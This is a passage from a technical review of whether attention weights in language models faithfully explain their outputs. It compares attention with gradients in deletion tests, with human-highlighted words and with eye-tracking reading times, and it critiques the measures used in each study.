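| Llama, long film reviews | 0.257 | 0.168–0.196 | 0.177 |
| Llama, sentences from reviews | 0.331 | 0.274–0.306 | 0.287 |
| Llama, yes/no questions about a passage | 0.239 | 0.285–0.296 | 0.229 |
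| Mistral, long film reviews | 0.272 | 0.173–0.197 | 0.189 |
| Mistral, sentences from reviews | 0.355 | 0.282–0.301 | 0.290 |
| Mistral, yes/no questions about a passage | 0.278 | 0.281–0.306 | 0.234 |

Attention was better than gradients at finding the words that led to a sentiment label, but worse at finding those that led to an answer to a question about a passage. On these questions, attention in Llama was barely better than chance. These results don't show that either method is better in general.

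Removing a word affects the output partly by changing where the remaining positions attend. When the researchers held the attention maps at their original values during the soft test, several gradient methods did slightly better than attention. They concluded that some attended words have little effect on the output through their content. Attention was still faster to compute, taking 0.31 seconds to score one film review in Llama, compared with 0.63 for simple gradients and 45.2 for a method that sets tokens to zero one at a time.

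### Comparing each map with random words

A 0.05 fall in probability is hard to interpret without knowing how far the probability would fall if other words were removed. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares each set of highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the probability is 0.72, and with an empty input it is 0.50. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the evidence for the label. If they preserve more of it than 46 of the 50 random sets do, the "win rate" is 92%, compared with about 50% by chance.

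This is a test of sufficiency only. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20% of tokens and disposed of the rest in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with stretches of other texts from the same dataset. They tested seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the attention over all heads and layers. Averaged over the seven models, the win rates were:

| Task | Attention, rest deleted | Gradients, rest deleted | Attention, rest replaced |
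|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 57% | 47% | 53% |
| Long film reviews | 69% | 65% | 74% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73% | 59% | 66% |
| News topics | 56% | 49% | 54% |

When words were deleted, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In Basu and Chakraborty's results, attention did better on news topics in six of the seven models, although they recommend gradients for that task. Of the 18 results below 50%, which they call "anti-faithful", 14 were for gradients and four for attention. That label is too strong for two of these results, 49.4% and 49.6%, which are barely below chance.

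Individual results differed widely from the averages. On long film reviews, the win rate of attention was 95% in Qwen 2.5 and 44% in GPT-2. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, it was 86% when the other words were deleted and 43% when they were replaced. For Qwen on the same task, it was about 77% with either method. The number of words kept again made a difference. On German texts, the win rate of GPT-2's attention rose from 47% with a tenth of the tokens kept to 67% with half of them kept. In BERT, attention significantly beat random words in 33% of long film reviews and gradients did so in 57%, whereas attention did better than gradients in most of the decoders.

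Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether attention is more faithful when it agrees better with people. For the sentence-pair task, annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The correlation between a map's overlap with these words and its win rate was 0.016 in GPT-2, 0.033 in DeepSeek and 0.016 in Mistral. A map that matched the annotators' words more closely was therefore no more likely to contain the words the model could rely on. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that plausibility can't establish faithfulness.

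The result doesn't show that the two properties are independent in general. It covers only one dataset and three models. It also compares individual examples within a model, so it doesn't rule out that a model or a head whose attention is more human-like overall is also more faithful. GPT-2 is also a poor test case. With the standard prompt, it chose the right label for 31% of the sentence pairs, and guessing among three labels would give 33%. There is no reason to expect a model that can't do the task to depend on the words that justify the right answer.

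### The effect of a word on next-word prediction

Most of these tests concern classification, but decoders are trained to predict the next token. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, measured how much each earlier word contributes to that prediction. They split the final vector into one part per input token and a remainder from the model's constant terms. To remove a word, they subtracted its part from the scores of all possible next tokens and recalculated the probabilities:

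$$\Delta LP=\log_2 P(\text{next word, full context})-\log_2 P(\text{next word, without the part from }w)$$

If "groom" has a probability of 0.50, and 0.125 without the part that comes from "wedding", the effect of "wedding" is log₂ 0.50 − log₂ 0.125 = −1 − (−3) = 2. The method never runs the model on an altered text, but like DePass, it leaves out any effect a word has by changing where other positions attend.

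Oh and Schuler found that the effect of removing a context word on a prediction correlated only weakly with attention weights in the 125-million-parameter version of the decoder OPT, over about 189 million pairs of a context word and a predicted word. The correlation was strongest in the first layer, before the model had mixed information from different words. Gradient norms correlated somewhat better, though still weakly. Oh and Schuler averaged the attention over the heads of each layer, so they could have missed a few informative heads, and the model is small by current standards. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify reading an average attention map as a list of the words behind a prediction.

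The influential words were mainly ones that often occur together with the predicted word, as "medical" does with "hospital". Grammatical links added less. When the next words were a singular proper noun for something already mentioned, the most influential word belonged to an earlier mention in 61% of cases, largely because texts repeat names. For personal pronouns the figure was 27%, lower than the 37% that choosing the most recent pronoun would have given. Someone asked which earlier word explains "she" would presumably point to the woman's name, so even an accurate account of what the model used would often differ from the human answer.

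### Deleting punctuation and function words

Special markers and the first token take most of the attention in many models, and punctuation takes a good deal in some. If these tokens do nothing except absorb surplus attention, deleting punctuation and function words should do little harm. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects, and on BABILong, which hides a few facts in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. They deleted punctuation, articles or stop words (common function words such as "the" and "and"). In a further condition, they asked GPT-4o to delete only stop words and punctuation whose loss would not alter the meaning. The models' accuracy, in per cent, was:

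| Test and model | Full text | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 38.7 |
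| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 30.8 |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by about one percentage point on MMLU and three to five on BABILong. Deleting stop words usually lowered them more. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that scores fell because models use these tokens to store context. In a separate experiment, they trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token. The reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives.

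The deletions alone are weak evidence for storage. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report deleting the same number of content words or random words for comparison, so any deletion of that size might cause similar losses. Stop words also carry meaning. Standard lists include "not" and "before", which can change an answer. Punctuation separates sentences, so without it a model may attach a fact to the wrong person.

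GPT-4o's deletions were meant to preserve meaning, but on BABILong they harmed Mistral and Qwen more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark, which left accuracies of 31.4% and 32.2%. If the harm comes from the missing tokens, deleting some of them should not be worse than deleting all of them. GPT-4o may have altered or dropped some of the facts while editing the long texts.

### Stored context or damaged text

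All deletion tests face the objection that they give the model text unlike anything it saw in training, such as "gorgeous seductive" or a review without articles or commas. Bastings and Filippova point out that a fall in probability may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of an important word. How researchers remove words can matter more than which words they remove. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted the unselected tokens of short film reviews in GPT-2, attention had a win rate of about 60%. When they replaced each one with an "unknown" token, the rate fell to 13%.

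Comparison with random words reduces the problem because both versions of the text are damaged, but one set of leftover words may still happen to form a more natural phrase than the other. Replacing words instead of deleting them makes the text look more normal but can introduce new evidence. If words such as "slow" and "familiar" from another review surround "gorgeous", they can also affect the model's output. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly advise reporting both methods and trusting a result more when they agree.

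Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the model's internal vectors rather than the text. They trained GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set either the vectors at the full stops and question mark or all the other vectors to zero, one layer at a time. They considered the punctuation positions necessary at a layer if zeroing them ruined the answers, and sufficient if the model still answered well when all the other positions were zeroed.

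The punctuation positions were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's, so the dependence on punctuation varies greatly between models. Much of the effect in GPT-2's later layers came from the question mark, which is the last token in the example. A decoder normally produces its answer from the last position, so the necessary information would have to reach that position whatever token ended the question. This part of the result may therefore have little to do with punctuation.

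Zero vectors are unnatural too, and one result looks like a side effect of using them. When the researchers kept only the question mark's vector at layer 4 of GPT-2, the model answered well. When they restored other words' vectors but left the full stops at zero, the model did worse the more vectors they restored. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. Since the model got worse as it came closer to its normal state, its performance after such a change needn't reflect how the intact model works.

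A less disruptive experiment gives the best support for stored context. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one the model had produced from real text, taken from the same position in a different prompt. They then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the other prompt jumped from just above 20% to about 60% at layer 4, and in GPT-2 the share also peaked at that layer. In both models, the influence of the sentence's own words fell sharply by the same layer, as one would expect if the full stop had already stored their content. The replacement had little effect on Gemma. Some models therefore seem to gather a sentence's content at its full stop, but this can't be assumed of decoders in general.

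In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) added learned gates that let less important tokens skip a layer, and trained the models with this skipping in place so that the models could adapt to it. Early layers used more computation on the start marker and punctuation, while deeper layers used more on content words. Early processing at punctuation therefore seems to be worth the computation, although the experiment doesn't show what that processing is for.

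Punctuation can also be direct evidence for a label. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) trained CamemBERT, a French encoder, to separate news articles from opinion pieces and analysed its decisions on 1,000 articles. Expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns stood out in opinion pieces, and reported speech and references to time stood out in news. The paper calls its maps attention maps, but they come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs of each layer, working back from the output to the words. The results therefore don't measure how much attention weight the punctuation received. They do show that an explanation isn't necessarily bad because it highlights punctuation. A reader might mark an exclamation mark as a reason to call an article opinion, but would be unlikely to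 mark the comma in the restaurant review as a reason to call it positive.

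## Comparisons with words that people highlight

Researchers ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then compare these highlights with the model's attention weights. This tests whether the model attends to the words a person would pick, whereas deleting words from the input can show which ones the model depends on. On short restaurant reviews, one recurrent network's attention matched people's highlights almost as closely as those highlights matched each other. Transformers have mostly done worse, although researchers tested them on other tasks and with other measures.

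### How researchers collect and score highlights

Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (*Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, 2020) collected highlights for 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three people labelled each review as positive, negative or neither, and marked the words that indicated its sentiment. In a pilot with eight participants, agreement was 73% when people had to read the whole review before marking anything and 69% when they marked words as they read. The main study therefore required people to read the whole review first.

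Workers paid per task have a reason to hurry. In another pilot, workers spent 44 seconds on a 50-word review and marked 9 words, compared with 70 seconds and 13 words for a 100-word review. Sen and colleagues took this as a sign that people were choosing words deliberately, though this evidence is indirect.

To compare highlights with attention weights, Sen and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve). It takes every pair of one highlighted and one unhighlighted word, and gives the share of pairs in which the highlighted word has more attention. An AUC of 1 means that all highlighted words rank above all the others, and 0.5 is what chance would give. Here are invented weights for five tokens of the restaurant review "The food was cold, but the staff was wonderful.":

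| | comma | wonderful | the | cold | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Highlighted | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Two highlighted and three unhighlighted tokens make six pairs. "Wonderful" ranks above "the" and "food" but below the comma, and "cold" ranks above only "food". The highlighted token ranks higher in three of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, which is chance level. Without the comma, it would rank higher in three of the remaining four pairs, and the AUC would rise to 0.75. A single token with a large attention weight can therefore lower the AUC even when the other weights match the highlights fairly well.

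Token F1 requires a list of selected words instead of a ranking. If an annotator highlighted two words, one can select the two with the most attention, here the comma and "wonderful". Only one of these is among the highlighted words, so precision and recall are both 0.5, and so is F1, their harmonic mean. This is slightly better than chance, because two words picked at random from these five would have an expected F1 of 0.4. The chance level rises with the share of words that people highlight, so an F1 score means little without a random baseline.

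Another measure, intersection over union, divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either, which gives 1/3 in the example. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, converts it into an F1 score:

$$\text{IoU-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

An IoU of 1/3 gives 0.5, the same as token F1. The two formulas are algebraically identical for any single text, so a paper that reports both scores in this form doesn't have two independent pieces of evidence.

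Span matching is much stricter than token F1, because the selected passage has to begin and end where the annotator's does. If an annotator marks "the staff was wonderful" and the attention map selects only "wonderful", token F1 is 0.4 but the span score is 0.

### Recurrent networks on restaurant reviews

Sen and colleagues trained networks to classify the Yelp reviews as positive or negative, separately for reviews of 50, 100 and 200 words. Two of the networks were LSTMs with a single attention layer. One read each review in both directions and the other only from left to right. The AUC scores were:

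| Comparison | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Bidirectional network with one person | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Bidirectional network with words all three people chose | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Bidirectional network with words any of the three chose | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| One-directional network with one person | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |

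On the shortest reviews, the bidirectional network's score was only about 0.05 below the agreement between people. It scored 0.79 against the words that all three people chose, but there were only about five of these per review, presumably the most obvious ones, and a fourth person might have scored even higher. The 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that the network matched people better than they matched each other.

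As reviews got longer, people's agreement with the network fell faster than their agreement with each other. Sen and colleagues explain that long reviews often contain conflicting opinions, which makes them harder for both people and networks. The network's accuracy also fell, from 0.93 to 0.88. But people still agreed with each other fairly well on 200-word reviews, so the difficulty of the texts can't account for the whole decline in agreement with the network.

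The one-directional network was almost as accurate as the bidirectional one on 50-word reviews (0.91), but its attention matched people's choices much less closely. In negative reviews, it selected 2.28 positive words for every negative word, compared with 0.20 for people and 0.19 for the bidirectional network. Sen and colleagues suggest that the bidirectional network is more human-like because it has information from both sides of each word. Another possible explanation is that the one-directional network attended to late positions, where its hidden states already contained information from earlier words.

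The bidirectional network and the annotators also favoured the same kinds of words. For 50-word reviews, Sen and colleagues compared the words that all three people chose with an equal number of the network's most-attended words:

| Word class | People | Bidirectional network |
|---|---|---|
| Singular nouns | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| Adjectives | 23.7% | 22.7% |
| Adverbs | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Past-tense verbs | 0.7% | 6.1% |
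| Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Determiners such as "the" | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Neither people nor the network selected many function words. Sen and colleagues say that adjectives make up 2% of all words in the reviews and nouns 9%, but their percentages for the whole collection add up to only about 32%. If the relative proportions are still right, the true shares are about 6% and 29%. People and the network would then still strongly favour adjectives, but their preference for nouns would be modest. They could also select similar proportions of each word type without selecting the same words, for example by marking different adjectives.

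None of these models was a transformer, so there was no need to choose among heads and layers, and no special tokens received most of the attention. Sen and colleagues conclude that attention in bidirectional networks can serve as a human-like explanation, but their results support this only for short reviews and recurrent networks.

### Emotional words in a small transformer

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether a transformer's attention concentrates on emotional words. They trained encoders with six layers of eight heads on two tasks. One was to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive, and the other was to predict how positive a speaker felt from moment to moment while telling a life story.

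An extra attention layer above each encoder assigned one weight to each position. Wu and colleagues traced these weights back through the encoder. At each layer, they divided each position's share of attention among the positions in the layer below, in proportion to the attention weights. An input word's score was the sum of the shares that reached it across all heads. Like rollout, the method leaves out the feed-forward networks, but unlike rollout, it also leaves out the residual connections. It connects each head only to the head with the same number in the next layer, even though the model mixes the outputs of all heads after each layer.

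Wu and colleagues compared each word's average score with its rating in a lexicon of nearly 14,000 English words. About 20 volunteers had rated each word from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). If positive and negative words both receive more attention than neutral ones, scores should be high at both ends of this scale and low in the middle. Quadratic fits showed this U-shape in both tasks, with quadratic coefficients of 0.283 for film reviews and 0.242 for life stories and standard errors of about 0.04. Words such as "painful" and "unsatisfying" ranked high, while common function words did not. Gradient scores showed no clear U-shape in either task.

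This is good evidence that attention can concentrate on meaningful words in a transformer, at least in small models trained only for a sentiment task. It is weaker evidence about individual reviews, because the volunteers rated words in isolation. A lexicon gives "wonderful" the same rating in "the staff was wonderful" and in "nobody would call the staff wonderful". A statistically significant curve also doesn't show how closely the scores follow the ratings. Attention could be higher on emotional words on average and still be low on the ones a reader would highlight in a particular sentence.

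### Decoder models

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the words that annotators highlighted with words selected using three decoders, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers ranked the words by attention or by gradients, or prompted the model to name the most important ones. For each text, they selected as many words as the annotators had highlighted. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, checking claims against evidence, and identifying the medical profession described in a biography.

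Before further training, the models were close to random guessing on sentence pairs and claims. These are the F1 scores in per cent after Fayyaz and colleagues had trained them on the tasks:

| Model | How the words were selected | Sentence pairs | Claims | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 42.1 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradients | 49.7 | 40.4 | 46.9 |
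| Mistral-7B | Prompt | 35.3 | 26.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Attention | 32.9 | 32.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Gradients | 46.6 | 38.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Prompt | 44.3 | 20.4 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Attention | 28.6 | 34.8 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradients | 44.6 | 35.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | 30.0 | 32.6 | 59.8 |

Attention in Mistral matched the words people highlighted clearly better than random on sentence pairs and biographies. In Llama-3, it was only about 1 to 2 points better than random on sentence pairs and claims, and in Llama-2 it was slightly worse than random on claims. Gradients matched people's highlights better than attention did in all nine comparisons, but attention did better than gradients in many deletion tests on decoders. This difference suggests that the method that agrees best with people needn't be the one that finds the most influential words.

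The score for biographies, 29.6, is more than seven points above its random baseline. The score for claims is higher, at 34.8, but it is less than one point above its own baseline.

Agreement with people can also depend on how well the model performs the task. Over ten rounds of training on claims, gradients multiplied by the input agreed more with people as accuracy rose, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97 in the three models. Attention's agreement with people changed much less. Training raised its score on sentence pairs by 5.9 points in Mistral but barely changed it in Llama-3. Poor task performance is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Llama-3's attention matched people so badly.

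A study of programming tasks found a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the parts of a task description that six models, including GPT-4, attended to with the parts that programmers attended to, and found a consistent mismatch. However, "attention" in this study also includes importance scores obtained by altering the input, and programmers often preferred those scores. The result is therefore not specifically about attention weights.

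### Medical codes and near-zero span matches

The lowest scores come from medical coding, the task of assigning standard diagnosis and procedure codes to a patient's record. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), annotators with medical training marked the passages that supported each code in 150 hospital discharge summaries. The paper compares these passages with the attention of three models: CAML, a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of neighbouring words; LAAT, a bidirectional LSTM; and PLM-ICD, a transformer trained on medical text.

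All three models have an additional attention layer above the network that reads the text. It computes a separate set of weights over the document for each code. Li and colleagues used these weights, so even the result for PLM-ICD does not concern the self-attention inside the transformer. They selected the 200 tokens with the most attention for each code and obtained these F1 scores on 64 of the summaries:

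| Source of the highlights | Exact spans | Exact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CAML (convolutional) | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| LAAT (recurrent) | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| PLM-ICD (transformer) | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Medical terms linked to each code | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2-Flash, asked to extract passages | 21.6% | 30.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models' attention does not align with human explanations. The scores make the mismatch look larger than it is, because the method selected 200 tokens per code, far more than people marked. For PLM-ICD, it selected 173,633 tokens in total, while the annotators highlighted 12,517. Even if the selection had included every highlighted token, precision would have been only 7.2% and F1 13.4%.

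Recall is a fairer measure. PLM-ICD's selection contained 32% of the highlighted tokens. According to Li and colleagues, 200 tokens are 11 to 16% of a document, so a random selection of that size would contain about the same percentage of the highlighted tokens. Attention therefore found two to three times as many of them as a random selection would, but missed about two thirds. In a separate test limited to the 50 most common codes and 50 tokens per code, PLM-ICD's exact-token F1 was 9.5% and its span F1 was 2.7%.

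Even people have difficulty matching spans exactly. One annotator marked "he was blown off by the lid" and the rest of the sentence, while the other also included "patient reports that". The span measure counts this as a complete failure, as it did when two highlights of "MRSA UTI", a bacterial infection, differed only by a trailing space. A near-zero span score mostly shows that attention weights don't mark whole phrases.

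### How much people disagree

A second annotator checked some of the codes in 13 of the discharge summaries. The two annotators' highlights had a token F1 of 53.3% and a span F1 of 31.6%. The second annotator marked 80% of the tokens that the first marked, but the first marked only 44% of the tokens that the second marked. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much to highlight.

Sen and colleagues report that some Yelp annotators marked a few strong words while others marked whole sentences. People also disagreed about what counts as an opinion. Some took "I come here often" as praise and others as neutral. One mixed review received all three possible labels. The person who called it positive marked "go for it" and the person who called it negative marked "otherwise look elsewhere", so an attention map for one label can't match both people's highlights.

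Agreement between annotators also depends on the task. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) had four people mark relevant words in eight datasets and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for easy science questions, but only 0.33 to 0.39 for three sentiment datasets and 0.29 for yes/no questions about a passage. These values are rough because the four people had only three texts per dataset in common. In *HateXplain* (2020), the annotators' highlights overlapped more than random highlights did, which at least shows that their choices were not arbitrary.

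Disagreement between people limits how closely attention maps can be expected to match any one person's choices. If two people's choices agree with an AUC of 0.74, a network that scores 0.70 against one of them is close to the best one can reasonably expect, although a perfect score is 1. In Sen and colleagues' 50-word reviews, people marked 10 to 12 words each, and an AUC of about 0.74 corresponds to roughly six or seven words in common.

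Attention weights can still score above this ceiling. A person's highlights are yes-or-no choices, so many pairs of words are tied, and the standard AUC counts a tie as half right. Attention weights rank every word, so they can score higher by ordering the tied words correctly. An attention map that captures what most people would mark can also agree with each person better than two people with unusual habits agree with each other.

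The way researchers merge several people's highlights changes the target too. Suppose all three annotators of the restaurant review mark "wonderful", two mark "staff" and one marks "cold". A map's two darkest words are "wonderful" and "cold". The same map then gets quite different scores:

| Rule for merging | Target words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by everyone | wonderful | 0.67 |
| Marked by at least half | wonderful, staff | 0.50 |
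| Marked by anyone | wonderful, staff, cold | 0.80 |

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which trains models on highlights, counts a word as highlighted if at least half of the annotators marked it. *Disagreeing Rationales* also keeps soft highlights, which record the share of annotators who marked each word. In the example, "wonderful" would get 1, "staff" 0.67 and "cold" 0.33. A map could then be compared with scores that distinguish a word one person marked from a word everyone marked.

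### Agreement with people and faithfulness

A map can agree perfectly with annotators and still be unfaithful, because the model may rely on a cue that no annotator would mark. If annotators marked only "wonderful" in the restaurant review, a misleading map that shaded "wonderful" darkest would get a higher AUC than a faithful map of the classifier that had learned to rely on "staff".

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) makes the same distinction and evaluates plausibility separately. Where annotators had marked fewer than two words on average, it measures how much attention must be counted before a marked word is included. For longer highlights, crowd workers judged whether attention maps were sensible explanations and which of two they preferred. Neither test changes the model's input or checks its output, so neither can show what the model used.

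The words a model names when asked for its reasons can be plausible without being faithful. In Fayyaz and colleagues' study, the words Llama-3 named matched those people highlighted in medical biographies far better than its attention or gradients did. But across the study's tests, such lists were less faithful than scores based on attention and gradients.

Poor agreement is equally weak evidence against faithfulness. When Li and colleagues kept only the 200 most-attended tokens, PLM-ICD's precision fell by 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for the full set. The model could still make most of its correct predictions from words that overlapped little with the annotators' highlights. Medical records often repeat the same finding in several places, so a model may use one mention while an annotator marks another.

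Tropeano and colleagues provide further evidence that agreement with human highlights and faithfulness can change separately. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five decoders and estimated how much each word mattered to the smaller models. Their estimates came from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which alter a text many times and measure how the output changes, rather than from attention weights. As they removed layers, agreement with human highlights remained broadly stable, while faithfulness varied considerably. When they removed eight layers from Llama-2, its accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 0.777 to 0.765. But comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness by how much the model's confidence drops without the highest-scoring words, fell from 0.282 to 0.112.

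Tropeano and colleagues point out that removing layers can also lower comprehensiveness by making a model less confident in general, so the fall doesn't prove that the explanations became less accurate. Their human highlights cover only 23 texts per dataset. Still, the results fit the near-zero correlations that Basu and Chakraborty found between agreement with annotators and the sufficiency of attention maps.

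Comparisons with highlights become more informative about faithfulness when the model has few other ways to reach the answer. In one sentence pair from Fayyaz and colleagues' study, the first sentence describes five children chasing a ball and the second describes ten children playing. The annotators marked "Five" and "ten" as the reason for a contradiction. If a model gives the right answer for this pair and changes it whenever someone makes the two numbers equal, it probably relies on the numbers, and a map that leaves them out is missing important information. The evidence would then come from changing the input, and the highlights would only help in choosing which words to change.

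## Comparisons with eye movements in reading

Eye tracking records how long people look at each word as they read, without asking them which words matter. In BERT and similar encoders, some attention scores have correlations of 0.7 or more with looking times. However, the number of letters in a word often predicts looking times just as well, so these correlations are weak evidence that attention goes to the words people consider important. In decoders, the correlations are mostly much lower.

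### What eye trackers measure

A reader's eyes stop briefly at one place and then jump to another. Each stop is called a fixation. First fixation duration is the length of the first stop on a word, and total reading time is the combined length of all stops on it, including any made after the reader goes back. *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* (Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2021) gives an example in which one person read "The soundtrack alone is worth the price of admission" to the end and then returned to "alone". The return added to the total reading time of "alone" but not to its first fixation duration.

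Readers also skip many words, which then have a reading time of zero. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read and compared responses written for a chatbot dataset, and their eyes stopped on only about half of the words.

The time a reader spends looking at a word measures how much processing the word needs, which depends only partly on its importance. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, summarise earlier research showing that people look longer at long, rare and surprising words, often skip short words, and look at function words less than at content words. Eye tracking also misses words that people take in without looking directly at them.

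Looking at text for longer doesn't necessarily mean approving of it, either. In the chatbot study, people spent slightly more time per word on the responses that the dataset's original annotators had ranked lower, even though those responses had shorter words on average.

### Studies of encoder models

Most of the studies below use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Hollenstein and Beinborn compared total reading times with two scores from BERT and two smaller related models. The scores were the average attention in the last layer and gradient-based saliency, which they computed by masking each word in turn and measuring how strongly the model's score for the missing word responded to small changes in each token. Saliency matched reading times far better than attention did, but they tested attention only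 in the last layer, where the vectors already mix information from many words.

Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, compared attention in every layer of 31 versions of 11 bidirectional transformers with six collections of English eye-tracking data. The first layer had the highest correlation with eye movements in 66.2% of cases. Model size made little difference, but training seemed to matter, since RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had lower correlations. In most cases, models whose attention was less like eye movements did better on language tasks.

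In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) tested how well attention flow, which traces attention through all the layers, correlates with people's reading times. They compared it with the E-Z Reader, a cognitive model that predicts fixation times from word predictability and rules about how the eyes move. On film reviews, the E-Z Reader did better than attention flow from BERT, RoBERTa or T5. On Wikipedia sentences, BERT's attention flow did better. Flow was weakest on the words that carry most of the content. For film reviews, its correlation with reading times was only 0.12 for proper nouns, 0.16 for common nouns and 0.16 for verbs. The E-Z Reader's correlations varied much less between types of word, and it also did better on words that were hard to predict.

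*A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to Dutch, German and Russian. Attention flow, first-layer attention and saliency correlated strongly with reading times, and last-layer attention correlated more weakly. The text seemed to affect the results more than the language did, since results for an English novel were closer to those for its Dutch translation than to those for other English sentences.

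The results for BERT models in ordinary reading, or mostly ordinary reading, were:

| Study | Text | Score from the model | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | English novel | Last-layer attention | 0.18 |
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | English novel | Saliency | 0.54 |
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Film reviews and Wikipedia | Last-layer attention | 0.11 |
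| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Film reviews and Wikipedia | Saliency | 0.68 |
| Bensemann and colleagues | English novel | First-layer attention | 0.82 |
| Bensemann and colleagues | Wikipedia | First-layer attention | 0.72 |
| Brandl and colleagues | 48 Wikipedia sentences | Last-layer attention | 0.12 |
| Brandl and colleagues | 48 Wikipedia sentences | Attention flow | 0.69 |
| Morger and colleagues | German textbooks | Best of the scores | About 0.8 |
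| Morger and colleagues | Russian sentences, English and Dutch novel | Best of the scores | About 0.5 |

### Word length and frequency

A high correlation with reading time can come from properties of words that have nothing to do with the task. Here are invented reading times for the restaurant review:

| | The | food | was | cold | but | the | staff | was | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
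| Reading time (milliseconds) | 60 | 210 | 90 | 230 | 110 | 50 | 240 | 80 | 380 |
| Letters | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Highlighted as the reason | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of letters in each word has a rank correlation of 0.91 with these times. A map that marks only "wonderful", the word most people would give as the reason for a positive label, has a correlation of 0.55, so it counts as much less "human-like" than word length by this measure.

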